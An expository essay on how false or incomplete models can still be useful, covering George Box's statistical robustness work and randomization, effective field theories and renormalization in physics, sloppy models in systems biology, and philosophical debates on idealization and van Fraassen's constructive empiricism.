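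In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) argued, against colleagues who wanted a single method for everything, that the two parts need different calculations. His example is a run of ten trials. Beforehand, the investigator expects about 20 per cent of them to succeed, and holds that belief about as firmly as if 4 of 20 earlier trials had succeeded. Three of the ten succeed. The sponsor combines old and new, (4 + 3) out of (20 + 10), and revises the estimate to 23 per cent. The critic calculates that the model would produce three successes in ten about 17 per cent of the time, and so finds no reason to doubt it. If eight had succeeded, the sponsor would have revised the estimate in the same way, to (4 + 8) out of 30, or 40 per cent. But the model would produce eight or more successes only about once in 800 runs, so something in it is probably wrong, and the sponsor's calculation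 would not reveal this.

An experiment on poisons shows one full pass through the loop. Forty-eight animals each received one of three poisons and one of four treatments, and the experimenters recorded how long each animal survived. A simple model adds an amount for the poison and an amount for the treatment to an average time, and treats the rest as error of constant size. But the residuals varied more in groups that lived longer. In 1964 Box and David Cox used the data to find a better scale, the reciprocal 1/time, which one can think of as a rate of dying. On that scale the scatter is about the same in every group, and the effects of poison and treatment are additive. According to Box, the gain in precision was equivalent to having nearly three times as many animals.

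Box had picked up the habit of iterating quickly in industry. In a piece collected in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, he recalled that chemists usually had their results within days, sometimes within minutes, and used each small group of runs to plan the next. They resisted statistics because they thought it would make them give up this way of working.

Box named two problems that arise when the loop breaks. "Cookbookery" was forcing every problem into one or two routine techniques without asking whether their assumptions fit. "Mathematistry" was developing theory for its own sake, which leads the theorist to redefine the problem rather than solve it. He thought statistics suffered badly from mathematistry, and as late as *Statistics for Discovery* (2000) he complained that the influence of mathematics had skewed the subject towards testing and away from finding things out.

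### Mice and tigers in a simulation

Box supported his warning about mice and tigers with numerical results from a simulation that he published in 1976 and repeated in 1979. It used a simple problem in which an experimenter has ten measurements made one way and ten made another, and wants to know whether the two averages really differ. The usual tool is the t-test, which compares the gap between the averages with the scatter inside each sample. The test assumes normal errors, and statisticians worried about that assumption had devised alternatives such as the Mann–Whitney test, which replaces the measurements with their ranks so that the shape of the distribution does not matter.

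Box drew 1,000 pairs of samples from identical populations, so every "significant" difference was a false alarm. At the 5 per cent level there should be about 50 of these, give or take 7. He used a normal population, a rectangular one (in which all values in a range are equally likely) and a highly skewed one. He then repeated the runs with errors that each depended partly on the one before, so that neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.4 in one version and −0.4 in another. Finally, he repeated everything with the measurements allotted to the two samples at random.

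The shape of the population had little effect, even on the t-test. Correlation between neighbouring observations made both the t-test and the rank test badly inaccurate, and random allocation corrected both. Box concluded that physically randomizing the experiment protected the experimenter far more than the choice of test did. In his view, the inventors of distribution-free tests had misdirected some of their effort.

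A short calculation shows why. For ten independent measurements of variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/10. If neighbours have correlation ρ, the nine neighbouring pairs add to this, and the variance becomes

(σ²/10) × (1 + 2 × 0.9 × ρ).

With ρ = 0.4 the bracket is 1.72, so the average varies much more than the t-test assumes. Because neighbouring values resemble each other, the scatter within a sample also looks smaller, by a factor of 0.92. Together these effects raise the rate of false alarms from 5 per cent to roughly 11 per cent for a one-sided test and 14 per cent for a two-sided one. With ρ = −0.4 the bracket is 0.28 and there are hardly any false alarms, but the test would also miss real differences.

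Random assignment works because it often splits neighbouring runs between the two methods. Suppose an experimenter makes twenty runs in a row and picks ten of them at random for the new method. Any two neighbouring runs are then slightly more likely to use different methods (10 chances in 19) than the same one (9 in 19). Their correlated errors reinforce each other when the runs use the same method and cancel when they use different methods, so on average almost nothing is left. The factor of 1.72 becomes 0.96, and the scatter that the t-test uses to judge the difference also shrinks to 0.96 of its proper value, so the two agree. The correlation is still there and the model behind the t-test is as wrong as before, but the error no longer does harm.

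This result is important to the question of whether a false model can stand in for a theory, because it concerns interventions. The experimenter can find out whether changing the method changes the outcome without a theory of why the errors are correlated. In *Must We Randomize Our Experiment?*, Box (1989) explained that such an experiment yields comparisons, not the exact result of using a method, and that the comparisons should hold up only in similar circumstances. Statistics cannot determine whether next year's circumstances are similar, so someone who knows the process has to judge.

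Box also thought experimenters did not always need to randomize. Every process drifts, because machines wear and operators forget, so a model that assumes steady conditions is wrong. But if the drift during the experiment is small compared with the differences sought, the model is good enough and randomizing is unnecessary. If drift is so bad that unrandomized results would mislead, and randomizing is impossible, he advised not running the experiment at all.

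### A rule for how wrong is too wrong

The 1979 paper turned the advice about worrying selectively into a formula. Let β measure how far the world departs from some assumption, with β₀ the value the model assumes, and let y be the result that the user cares about. To a first approximation,

error in y ≈ (β − β₀) × (rate at which y changes as β changes).

The harm done by a departure from a model's assumptions depends on both its size and how sensitive the result is to it, so a small departure can do great harm and a large one none. Statisticians can derive the sensitivity mathematically, but they need evidence about the world to find the size of the departure, and Box thought his colleagues had neglected this.

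Excess kurtosis, the measure of non-normality used here, reflects how prone a distribution is to extreme values. It is 0 for the normal curve and 3 for Box's skewed population. The simulation results are variances, expressed as multiples of what they would be if the assumptions held.

| Departure from the assumptions | Size | Result | Sensitivity | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring errors correlated | 0.4 | Variance of an average of ten | 1.8 | 0.72 |
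| Excess kurtosis | 3 | Variance of an average of ten | 0 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 3 | Variance of an estimated variance (large sample) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The same departure, excess kurtosis, is harmless when comparing averages but ruinous when comparing the variability of two processes. Box (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled his 1953 paper, which showed that tests on averages are far more robust to non-normal errors than tests on variances. Textbooks of the day advised testing whether the variances were equal before comparing the averages, which Box had likened to putting out in a rowing boat to see whether the sea was calm enough for an ocean liner.

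Levins looked for robustness by comparing whole models, whereas Box changed one assumption and measured what happened to the answer.

The rule also helps an analyst choose between two ways of dealing with a suspected fault in a model. *The Duality of Diagnostic Checking and Robustification in Model Building* (Bailey and Box, 1980) compares them. The analyst can leave the fault out of the model and check for it afterwards, or allow for it from the start. Checking takes less work, but it fails when a fault is too small to show up in the data and still large enough to spoil the answer. Examples are non-normality in a small experiment on variances and occasional blunders. If each measurement has a one in twenty chance of being bad, a set of twenty has nearly a two-thirds chance of containing at least one bad measurement. Box thought models should routinely allow for blunders.

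### Share prices and car production

A study of British share prices shows a tiger at work. In 1969 the statisticians Patrick Coen, E. D. Gomme and Maurice Kendall took 55 quarterly values of the Financial Times index of ordinary shares and fitted the equation

share index = a + b × time + c × (car production six quarters earlier) + d × (commodity prices seven quarters earlier) + error.

The model fit the data very well, and the coefficients c and d were many times larger than their calculated uncertainties. The three concluded that car production and commodity prices were leading indicators that could forecast the stock market more than a year ahead.

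They had used ordinary least squares, which treats the error in each quarter as independent of the one before. But a share index wanders. If it stands above the fitted line this quarter, it will probably stand above it next quarter as well, so 55 quarters contain far fewer than 55 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that the errors and the car figures each carry over 95 per cent of their value from one quarter to the next. In a long series the true variance of c is then larger than the calculated one by a factor of about

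(1 + 0.95²)/(1 − 0.95²) = 19.5,

and the apparent significance of c is more than four times too high. For the share equation, Box put the exaggeration at about tenfold.

In 1971 Box and Paul Newbold fitted the relation again, allowing for the correlation, and the effects of cars and commodities vanished. They also got much better forecasts from a simpler rule that used today's price as the forecast of the future price. In 1977 Lars Pallesen, a doctoral student at Wisconsin, reanalyzed the data with a method that estimated the amount of carry-over from them, and the estimates shifted dramatically.

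The models Lucas criticized forecast well until someone used them to make policy. The share-price equation fitted past data very well by the usual measures, but it forecast no better than a rule with no parameters, even in familiar cases, where forecasting is the easiest task for a theory. A critic could have found the fault in an afternoon by plotting each residual against the one before it.

### Did Box think useful models were enough?

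People quote the aphorism to mean that truth does not matter if a model works, and some of Box's remarks can be read that way. In the 1979 paper he wrote that there is no need to ask whether a model is true, since the answer must be no if "truth" means the whole truth. He wrote that the only question of interest is whether the model is "illuminating and useful". People who repeat this usually leave out "illuminating".

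His example there, which *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024) reproduces, is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is pressure, V volume, T temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. No real gas obeys it exactly. Box praised it because it is often a good approximation and "furthermore" because its structure is informative, since it springs from a physical view of how gas molecules behave. The physical view takes two lines. If N molecules of mass m fly about freely with average squared speed v², their impacts on the walls produce a pressure P = Nmv²/3V. Temperature measures their energy of motion, mv²/2 = 3kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, as in Drude's gas of electrons. Putting these together gives PV = NkT, which is the same law with nR written as Nk.

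The derivation of the ideal gas law ignores the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, so a user can expect the law to fail when the molecules are crowded together. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the law is off by about half a per cent at ordinary pressure, but at fifty times that pressure the gas takes up about 30 per cent less room than the law predicts. Someone with only a curve fitted to measurements of P, V and T would have to discover this failure by accident.

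Box's early work in chemistry went the same way, from a fitted formula towards a mechanism. When he wanted the best conditions for a reaction, he would vary the temperature x₁ and the time x₂ and fit a surface to the yield:

yield = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂.

This polynomial is a flexible surface used to find a maximum, and it isn't meant to describe how molecules behave. But in 1955 Box and P. V. Youle published a paper whose subtitle refers to a link between the fitted surface and the "basic mechanism of the system", and Box was still citing it in the 1980s.

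A simplified case shows how such a link can help. Suppose that the fitted surface is a long ridge, with many combinations of temperature and time giving the same best yield of 50 per cent. Suppose also that the raw material turns into the product at a rate k₁ and that the product decays into waste at a rate k₂. Chemists can show that the best yield depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and that it is 50 per cent when k₁ is twice k₂. If heating speeds up both reactions equally, a hotter reactor reaches the same 50 per cent sooner, which explains the ridge. Chemists can also use the rates to work out how to raise the yield above 50 per cent. The surface can't show this because it was fitted only to temperature and time. A catalyst that made k₁ four times k₂ would raise the best yield to 63 per cent.

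Practice sometimes ran ahead of theory, and Box was happy to let it. In the 1950s businesses adopted exponential smoothing, a rule of thumb that corrects each sales forecast by a fixed fraction of the last error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual sales − old forecast).

The rule worked, although nobody had derived it. Statisticians later found that it gives the best possible forecast for one particular kind of wandering series. With α = 1 it becomes the rule that beat the car-production equation. Box concluded that a successful rule of thumb implies an unstated model, and that there is "great virtue" in stating that model so that people can check whether it suits the case at hand.

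Box's position was between Friedman's view and a demand for complete theories. He was content to use a polynomial as long as it was useful, and he treated its success as a reason to ask why it worked.

### Objections

Cox, who had worked with Box on the poison data, thought the aphorism unhelpful. According to *All models are wrong*, he commented in 1995 that the word "model" already implies simplification, so calling a model wrong because it simplifies adds nothing. Statistical models, like others in science, are idealized representations meant to capture the important aspects of a system. This is hard to dispute and close to what Box wrote about gases. Cox's complaint shows how coarse the word "wrong" is. It covers both a gas law that is off by half a per cent and a baseless share-price equation, and the slogan alone doesn't help distinguish them. Box's answer was his rule about transmitted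 error, but hardly anyone quotes it.

Mark van der Laan, a biostatistician at Berkeley, is much harsher, and has called the saying "complete nonsense", according to Alteryx's *Essentially, all models are wrong, but some models are useful*. He objects that statisticians use it to excuse choosing whatever model is convenient, usually one that has only a few parameters and that everybody knows is false. He wants them to learn how the data were generated, assume only what they know, and leave the rest to flexible machine-learning methods.

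He is right that the excuse gets more dangerous as data sets grow. Suppose a convenient model puts an estimate 0.1 too high, and single measurements have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 measurements the random error is also about 0.1, so the model's fault hardly shows. With 10,000 measurements the random error is 0.01, and the usual 95 per cent interval reaches only 0.02 either side of an estimate that is still 0.1 too high. The same fault now leads the analyst to report a wrong answer with great confidence.

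But this objection applies more to people who quote Box than to Box himself. He had written that with enough observations an analyst can estimate from the data how far a model's assumptions are off, without relying on prior belief, and a critic who looks at 10,000 residuals has a good chance of seeing the fault. He and van der Laan also agree on the point that matters most in practice, that an analyst has to know how the data came about, which randomization ensures. They differ over small samples. Fifteen measurements are too few for a flexible method, so the analyst has to make assumptions.

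Another objection is that a properly validated model is not wrong. If an engineer says that a formula gives the pressure to within 1 per cent, between stated temperatures and pressures, that claim is either true or false, and tests can show that it is true. The statistician Thaddeus Tarpey similarly reversed the slogan to "all models are right, most are useless", arguing that a model goes wrong only when somebody mistakes it for the thing itself. Musgrave's negligibility assumptions can be true in the same way.

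This way of talking is clearer, and it would not have troubled Box, since his question of how wrong a model must be before it stops being useful is about tolerances. But the difficulty now lies in the words "between stated temperatures and pressures", because tests establish the claim only for the conditions tested. Someone who has checked the ideal gas law for carbon dioxide near ordinary pressure needs either more tests or an understanding of how the molecules behave to learn that the formula will be 30 per cent out in a gas cylinder.

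## Why an incomplete theory can be accurate: effective theories from the 1970s on

The derivation of the ideal gas law shows roughly where the law will fail. Since the 1970s physicists have had a systematic way to judge where a theory will fail, even when nobody knows the underlying details. They use effective theories, which are accurate over one range of scales and leave out what happens at much smaller ones, and they can estimate the error this causes.

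### Details that average out

In the easiest cases, the small-scale details average out. Suppose two kinds of particle hop along a line. Red particles move one place left or right at each step, with equal odds. Blue particles stay put three times out of four and otherwise jump two places left or right, also with equal odds. After one step their distributions are clearly different. But both have an average movement of zero and a variance of 1 per step, so after 100 steps both have spread into nearly the same bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of 10 places. Between step 1 and step 100, the excess kurtosis, which Box used to measure departures from the normal curve, goes from −2 to −0.02 for red and from +1 to +0.01 for blue.

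*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes liquids in the same way. Two liquids may have completely different molecules, but over lengths and times much larger than the molecular ones, their flow depends only on density and viscosity. Engineers can measure both without a theory of the molecules.

### Magnets, steam and renormalization

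This kind of simple averaging fails at a critical point. As the pressure on boiling water rises, the densities of water and steam get closer, until they are equal at 218 atmospheres and 374 °C. The fluid then contains drops and bubbles of every size, from atomic to visible, and looks milky. Similarly, a magnet at T_c, the temperature where it loses its magnetism, contains patches of aligned atoms of all sizes.

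In 1937 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau treated such cases as if averaging worked. He wrote the free energy of a magnet with magnetization M, for small M, as

F = RM² + UM⁴,

where U is roughly constant and R is proportional to T − T_c. A magnet settles where F is lowest. Below T_c, where R is negative, this gives M² = −R/(2U), so M grows as (T_c − T)^½. If the temperature moves 100 times closer to T_c, the magnetization should fall tenfold. In experiments the exponent is near 1/3, and the fall is closer to fivefold. As Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, explained, Landau had assumed that only atomic-scale fluctuations matter, which would be correct in a world with more than four dimensions.

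The American physicist Leo Kadanoff found a better approach in 1966. He used the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and prefer to agree with their neighbours, and changed the scale step by step:

1. Divide the grid into small blocks and replace each block by one spin, pointing the way most of its members do.
2. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the original spins were.
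3. Work out how strongly the new spins must influence each other to reproduce the old behaviour, and start again.

The procedure is called renormalization. For a single row of spins it is exact, and it is simplest to sum over every second spin instead of forming blocks. If K is the strength of the coupling between neighbours relative to the temperature, one step replaces it by K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

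Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. At large enough scales, the spins are effectively independent, which is why a one-dimensional Ising magnet has no lasting magnetization at any temperature above absolute zero.

In two or three dimensions there is a critical coupling at which the system looks the same after every step. Small departures from this state either grow or shrink. In three dimensions, each doubling of the scale multiplies a departure in temperature by about 3, while an extra coupling between more distant spins shrinks to about 0.56 of its previous size or less. After ten doublings, the temperature departure is about 60,000 times larger and the extra coupling about 300 times smaller. Only departures in temperature and magnetic field grow, and physicists call these two parameters relevant and the others irrelevant.

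Kenneth Wilson turned this into a general method of calculation in 1971 that averages over fluctuations one length scale at a time. Even the deliberately crude version in his Nobel lecture gives a magnetization exponent of about 0.3 in three dimensions, much closer to the measured value than Landau's 0.5.

Fluids and magnets share critical behaviour because repeated averaging removes most of their microscopic details. The quantity that matters in a fluid is how far the density lies above or below its critical value. In a magnet whose spins must point along one axis, it is the magnetization along that axis. Both quantities are single numbers that can be positive or negative, and both systems are three-dimensional. According to *Theories of Matter* (2010), the symmetry of this quantity and the dimension of space mainly determine how a phase transition is classified. Magnets whose spins can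 point in any direction have a different symmetry and a slightly different exponent.

*100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) recounts how Kadanoff used this result, known as universality, to justify studying highly simplified models. The Ising model describes steam very unrealistically, but it gives the right exponent. It can't give water's critical temperature of 374 °C, because that depends on details that renormalization discards.

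### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi proposed that the four particles interact at a single point, with a strength G_F that experimenters had to measure. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between them. Its mass M is about 80 GeV, or some 85 times the mass of a proton. The strength of the interaction is proportional to

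g²/(M² − q²),

where g measures how strongly the W interacts with other particles and q is the momentum it carries, in units of energy. When q is small this can be expanded:

1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²)(1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory amounts to keeping only the first term, 1. The error, as a share of the exact value, is then q²/M². Including the next term reduces it to q⁴/M⁴.

| Momentum carried, q | Error of Fermi's theory | Error with one correction |
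|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV (typical of beta decay) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 GeV | 0.016% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 GeV | 1.6% | 0.024% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% |
| 80 GeV | 100% | 100% |

Near 80 GeV the corrections stop shrinking, and adding more of them doesn't help, because there is enough energy to produce a real W boson.

Fermi knew nothing of the W, but his theory contained a warning. G_F has the units of 1/energy², so the calculated chance of a collision between particles grows with energy, and at a few hundred GeV it exceeds 100 per cent. The theory had to fail by then. Physicists could also guess at the mass of a missing particle. In the full theory

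G_F = g²/(4√2 M²),

and the measured G_F then gives M ≈ g × 123 GeV. Low-energy experiments determine only the ratio g²/M², which is why Fermi could do without either number. The true g is about 0.65, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W in 1983.

Unlike a fitted curve, the theory also works on new kinds of cases. The muon and the tau are heavier relatives of the electron. *Effective Field Theory* explains that the units alone require the rate of a weak decay to be proportional to G_F² times the fifth power of the decaying particle's mass. The tau, which physicists discovered four decades after Fermi's paper, is 16.8 times as heavy as the muon, so it should decay into an electron and neutrinos about 1.35 million times as fast. The measured ratio is also about 1.35 million. The rule fails for the top quark, which is heavier than the W.

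Before the 1970s, many physicists regarded theories like Fermi's as defective because they are not renormalizable, meaning that exact calculations require infinitely many new parameters. The expansion largely answers this objection, because a calculation at 10 GeV needs only one correction to bring the error within 0.1 per cent. But the error estimate assumes that the theory leaves out only heavy particles, so an undiscovered light particle that interacted very weakly could make it wrong.

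### The Standard Model and gravity

The Standard Model is the current theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, and many physicists now treat it as an effective theory too, although nobody knows the more complete theory behind it. Physicists add every correction that the Standard Model's symmetries allow, divided by powers of an unknown energy Λ, and look for the effects of these corrections. The largest one gives neutrinos a mass of roughly v²/Λ, where v = 246 GeV is a constant associated with the Higgs boson, the particle connected with the masses of other particles. Neutrinos do have mass, which may come from this correction or from another source. If it comes from this correction, a mass of 0.05 electronvolts would put Λ near 10¹⁵ GeV.

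The American physicist John Donoghue applied the method to gravity. In *General relativity as an effective field theory* he calculated the leading quantum correction to Newton's law. The energy of two masses at a distance r has the form

V = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × [1 + a·G(m₁ + m₂)/(rc²) + b·Għ/(r²c³)].

The term with *a* comes from Einstein's theory without quantum effects. The term with *b* is the quantum correction, and later work put *b* at about 1.3. At the width of a proton, 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the correction is about 3 parts in 10⁴⁰. According to *The Quantum Theory Of Gravitation, Effective Field Theories, and Strings* (2024), Donoghue put off the calculation for years because the answer was obviously too small to measure, and he enjoyed telling relativity experts that he could do it.

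The result matters for Wigner's "nightmare" of contradictory theories because quantum theory and general relativity combine without contradiction and give definite predictions at any energy physicists can reach. The combination breaks down only near 10¹⁹ GeV, so it does not determine what happens at the centre of a black hole.

### Sloppy models

Biologists rarely have a heavy particle or a tiny length to expand in. Many of their models have dozens of parameters, most of them unmeasured, yet some predict well. Physicists at Cornell and their collaborators call such models "sloppy", because large changes in most combinations of the parameters hardly affect the predictions.

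They measure this with the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂, … predicts measurements y₁, y₂, …, each with a random error of size σ. The entry for a pair of parameters is

g_jk = Σᵢ (1/σ²) × (∂yᵢ/∂θ_j) × (∂yᵢ/∂θ_k).

The Fisher information matrix measures how far the predictions move, in units of the measurement error, when the parameters change. It gives a set of independent combinations of parameters, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. The data determine each combination to within about 1/√λ.

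A mixture of two radioactive substances gives a total signal of e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t), where the decay rates θ₁ and θ₂ are 1 and 1.2. If an experimenter measures the signal at times 0.5, 1 and 2 with an error of 0.01, the data determine a combination close to the sum of the rates to within 0.014, but one close to their difference only to within 0.27, because raising one rate while lowering the other barely changes the total. The experimenter can still predict the signal at time 1.5 very well without knowing either rate precisely.

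In 2007 Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell signalling, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how the level of every molecule over time responded to proportional changes in the parameters. All 17 models were sloppy, meaning that their eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity to different combinations of parameter changes, were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear line between combinations that matter and those that don't. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. They also calculated that, in most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100 per cent if a biologist had 100 data points for each parameter, with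 10 per cent errors.

They also studied a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted it to 68 data points from 14 experiments, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the fitted model tightly predicted the activity of a protein called ERK after an experimenter blocks one branch of the network. To predict as well from direct measurements, biologists would have to measure all 24 of the parameters involved to within 25 per cent, and missing one would usually make the prediction useless. Experiments have confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions, a kind of prediction that fitted models of whole economies made badly.

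Transtrum and colleagues show how to find the simpler model inside the sloppy one. They push the least important combination of parameters to an extreme value, drop it, refit and repeat. A typical reaction in the growth-factor model runs at the rate

k[A][B]/(K + [A]),

where [A] and [B] are concentrations. If K is much larger than [A], the rate is nearly (k/K)[A][B], and only the ratio k/K matters, just as only g²/M² matters at low energy in Fermi's theory. Repeating such steps reduced the model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations, and it still fits the data and makes the same predictions.

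Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, connected sloppiness with renormalization. They took a hopping model like the one with red and blue particles, with seven parameters for the chances of each jump. When they observed the particles after one step, every parameter was equally easy to measure. After several steps, only a few combinations remained easy to measure, chiefly the total number of particles, their average drift and their rate of spreading, which are the quantities in the standard diffusion equation. They then simulated a 13-parameter Ising model on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical point and observed fewer and fewer of the spins. Two combinations stayed measurable, corresponding to temperature and magnetic field. Neither model was sloppy when observed in full detail.

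This partly explains why extra parameters do so little damage in many models. By Box's formula, pσ²/n, each added parameter increases the variance of the predictions when parameters can move the predictions freely, but in a sloppy model most of them can't. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that if a model's predictions vary smoothly enough, for instance over time, they must lie close to a surface with only a few wide dimensions. The extra parameters then have too little effect to fit the noise.

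The theory is still incomplete. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) calls it an open question why sloppiness is so common. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes it partly to the questions people ask, which are usually about collective behaviour. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of a developing fly embryo and a crab's nerve cells, but warns that nobody can simplify such a system just by deleting what has little effect. The unimportant directions are mixtures of many parameters, not separate parts.

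### Where scales do not separate

A sloppy model lacks the warning that Fermi's theory has. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, tested the growth-factor model on experiments unlike those used for the original fit. Other researchers had searched more than 160,000 possible experiments and picked five that should pin down all 48 parameters to within 10 per cent. White and colleagues simulated these five with a more detailed, 70-parameter version of the network, which stood in for a real cell, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. A good model's total squared error, in units of the noise, should have been about 7,000, the number of data points, but the error never fell below 96,000. The error was this large even though they had chosen the detailed model's parameters so that the simplification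 would look accurate to 10 per cent for each reaction taken alone.

The new experiments had made previously harmless omissions matter. The researchers' second case used real measurements of how intestinal cells survive radiation. There too, a model that roughly fitted 19 experiments failed once they had added 16 more. The physicists' effective theories and sloppy models both work without the missing details. I think the main difference is that only a physicist with a small quantity such as q²/M² can calculate beforehand when those details will start to matter.

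Turbulence also lacks a gap between scales. Eddies thousands of miles across break up into smaller ones, and so on down to millimetres. Wilson estimated that a simulation of the atmosphere covering all of them would need about 10²⁵ grid points. The equations of fluid flow are a good effective theory of molecules, but a weather model with coarse grid boxes has to use approximate formulas for the eddies too small for its grid, and nobody can calculate the errors of those formulas from a simple ratio of scales.

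The Higgs boson's mass, 125 GeV, is puzzlingly small. In the usual calculation, interactions with other particles change the square of this mass by an amount that grows as Λ², where Λ is the energy up to which the Standard Model holds. If Λ is near 10¹⁹ GeV, the contributions must cancel to about 32 digits to give the observed mass. In renormalization, the Higgs mass is a relevant parameter, like the temperature an experimenter sets for a magnet, and it stays small only if something tunes it. Nobody knows what set it. Many physicists expected new particles not far above 125 GeV to explain it, but the Large Hadron Collider has so far found none. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) argues that at least some versions of the puzzle depend on whether the quantities that must cancel are real features of the world or only products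 of a mathematical convention.

### Do effective theories describe what is there?

The philosopher Porter Williams argued in 2019 that if a theory is right only up to some energy, we should still believe some of what it implies about unseen things. His version of realism, which *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) calls attractive, recommends believing the parts of an effective theory that hold up whatever happens at shorter distances. *Bottoms Up* (2022) quotes his test, that such things must be accessible "in a variety of independent ways". Renormalization seems to help, because it shows which parts depend on the unknown details. A realist can then believe in protons without accepting the theory's account of what happens at 10¹⁹ GeV.

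Laura Ruetsche, another philosopher, had proposed a similar view in 2018 but doubted that it could answer sceptics. The calculation shows that low-energy results are the same for a wide range of possible high-energy theories, but these are all quantum field theories with the same fields, and the true theory might be of another kind. This resembles the objection to Levins's "independent lies", that agreement among existing models is little evidence about models nobody has considered.

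Ruetsche's objection seems logically correct, and general relativity is a historical example, because nobody would have reached curved space by adding small terms to Newton's law. The objection still leaves room for the limited realism that the history of astronomy supports. In 1993 Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber went further and suggested that there may be no final theory, only an endless tower of effective ones. In that case, there would be no complete theory for a useful model to replace.

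### How much of Wigner's puzzle this answers

Wigner asked why simple formulas are so much more accurate than the data that suggested them. Effective theories give the best available answer for some of his cases. Newton's data were too rough to fix the exponent in his law of gravity. But in an effective theory built on relativity and quantum mechanics, the force carried by a massless particle in three dimensions falls off as 1/r², so an exponent such as 2.003 is ruled out. Whatever the theory omits appears as separate terms that fade faster, such as 1/r³ and 1/r⁴. For the Earth and the Moon, the largest correction is a few parts in a hundred billion, which is why Newton's law is so accurate even though his data only roughly supported an exponent of 2.

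The same reasoning explains much of the success with helium. The terms that relativity adds to the simple equation for its electrons are small compared with the original terms, by a factor of roughly the square of the ratio of the electrons' speed to the speed of light, or about one part in 5,000.

Transtrum and colleagues suggest that sloppiness explains why people can understand the world. They are less sure outside physics, and ask whether researchers in biology and economics simply choose subjects in which they can see patterns. In physics, the difficulty is that the effective-theory method assumes quantum mechanics and relativity. Renormalization shows why a physicist can ignore the W boson when calculating neutron decay, but it doesn't explain why neutrons and W bosons obey quantum mechanics.

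## Can a false model explain? Philosophers on idealization and understanding since 1980

Fermi's theory of beta decay left out the W boson, and physicists can calculate how much this affects its predictions. Nobody can similarly calculate how much an omission affects a theory's explanations. Some philosophers think only the truth explains, so that neither Ptolemy's circles nor, strictly, Newton's force of gravity ever explained why the planets move as they do. Others think a false model can explain very well. The modern argument began in 1980 with Bas van Fraassen, who thought science could succeed without true theories.

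### Accepting a theory without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended a new version of instrumentalism. Older instrumentalists had treated talk of electrons as a calculating device. Van Fraassen took it literally, as a claim that is either true or false, but denied that science aims to find out whether it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he held that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Scientists who accept a theory believe it is empirically adequate and commit to working with it. "Observable" means observable by people without instruments. A distant moon counts, because a traveller close enough could see it, but an electron does not.

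One of van Fraassen's cases is Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. In a simplified version, an oil drop with a mass of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms hangs still between two charged plates when the electric force qE balances its weight. If the field E is 32,700 volts per metre, the drop's charge q is 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Other drops carry 3.2 or 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, always a whole multiple of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A realist concludes that Millikan measured a property of a particle. Van Fraassen described Millikan as using a regularity in how visible drops move to fill in a number that the theory had left blank.

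Van Fraassen stops at belief in a theory's empirical adequacy out of caution. That belief and belief in the theory's truth both go beyond the evidence, but belief in its truth goes further, and scientists can do their work without it. Critics doubt that caution justifies stopping there. Empirical adequacy covers future events too, so anyone who believes in it already trusts an inference from what people have seen to what they haven't. John Norton, in *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), concludes that the view rests on a hidden scepticism about learning from experience at all. If people gained migrating birds' ability to sense the Earth's magnetic field, van Fraassen would let them believe in the field, though physicists may already map it better with compasses.

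An empirically adequate theory would be enough for forecasting, in familiar cases and new ones, but it may not be enough for questions about imagined interventions, because adequacy concerns only what actually happens. Doubling the Sun's mass would shorten Earth's year to 258 days, but nobody will ever do it, so an adequate theory could get the length of that year wrong. Van Fraassen treated such questions as being about the theory's models rather than the world.

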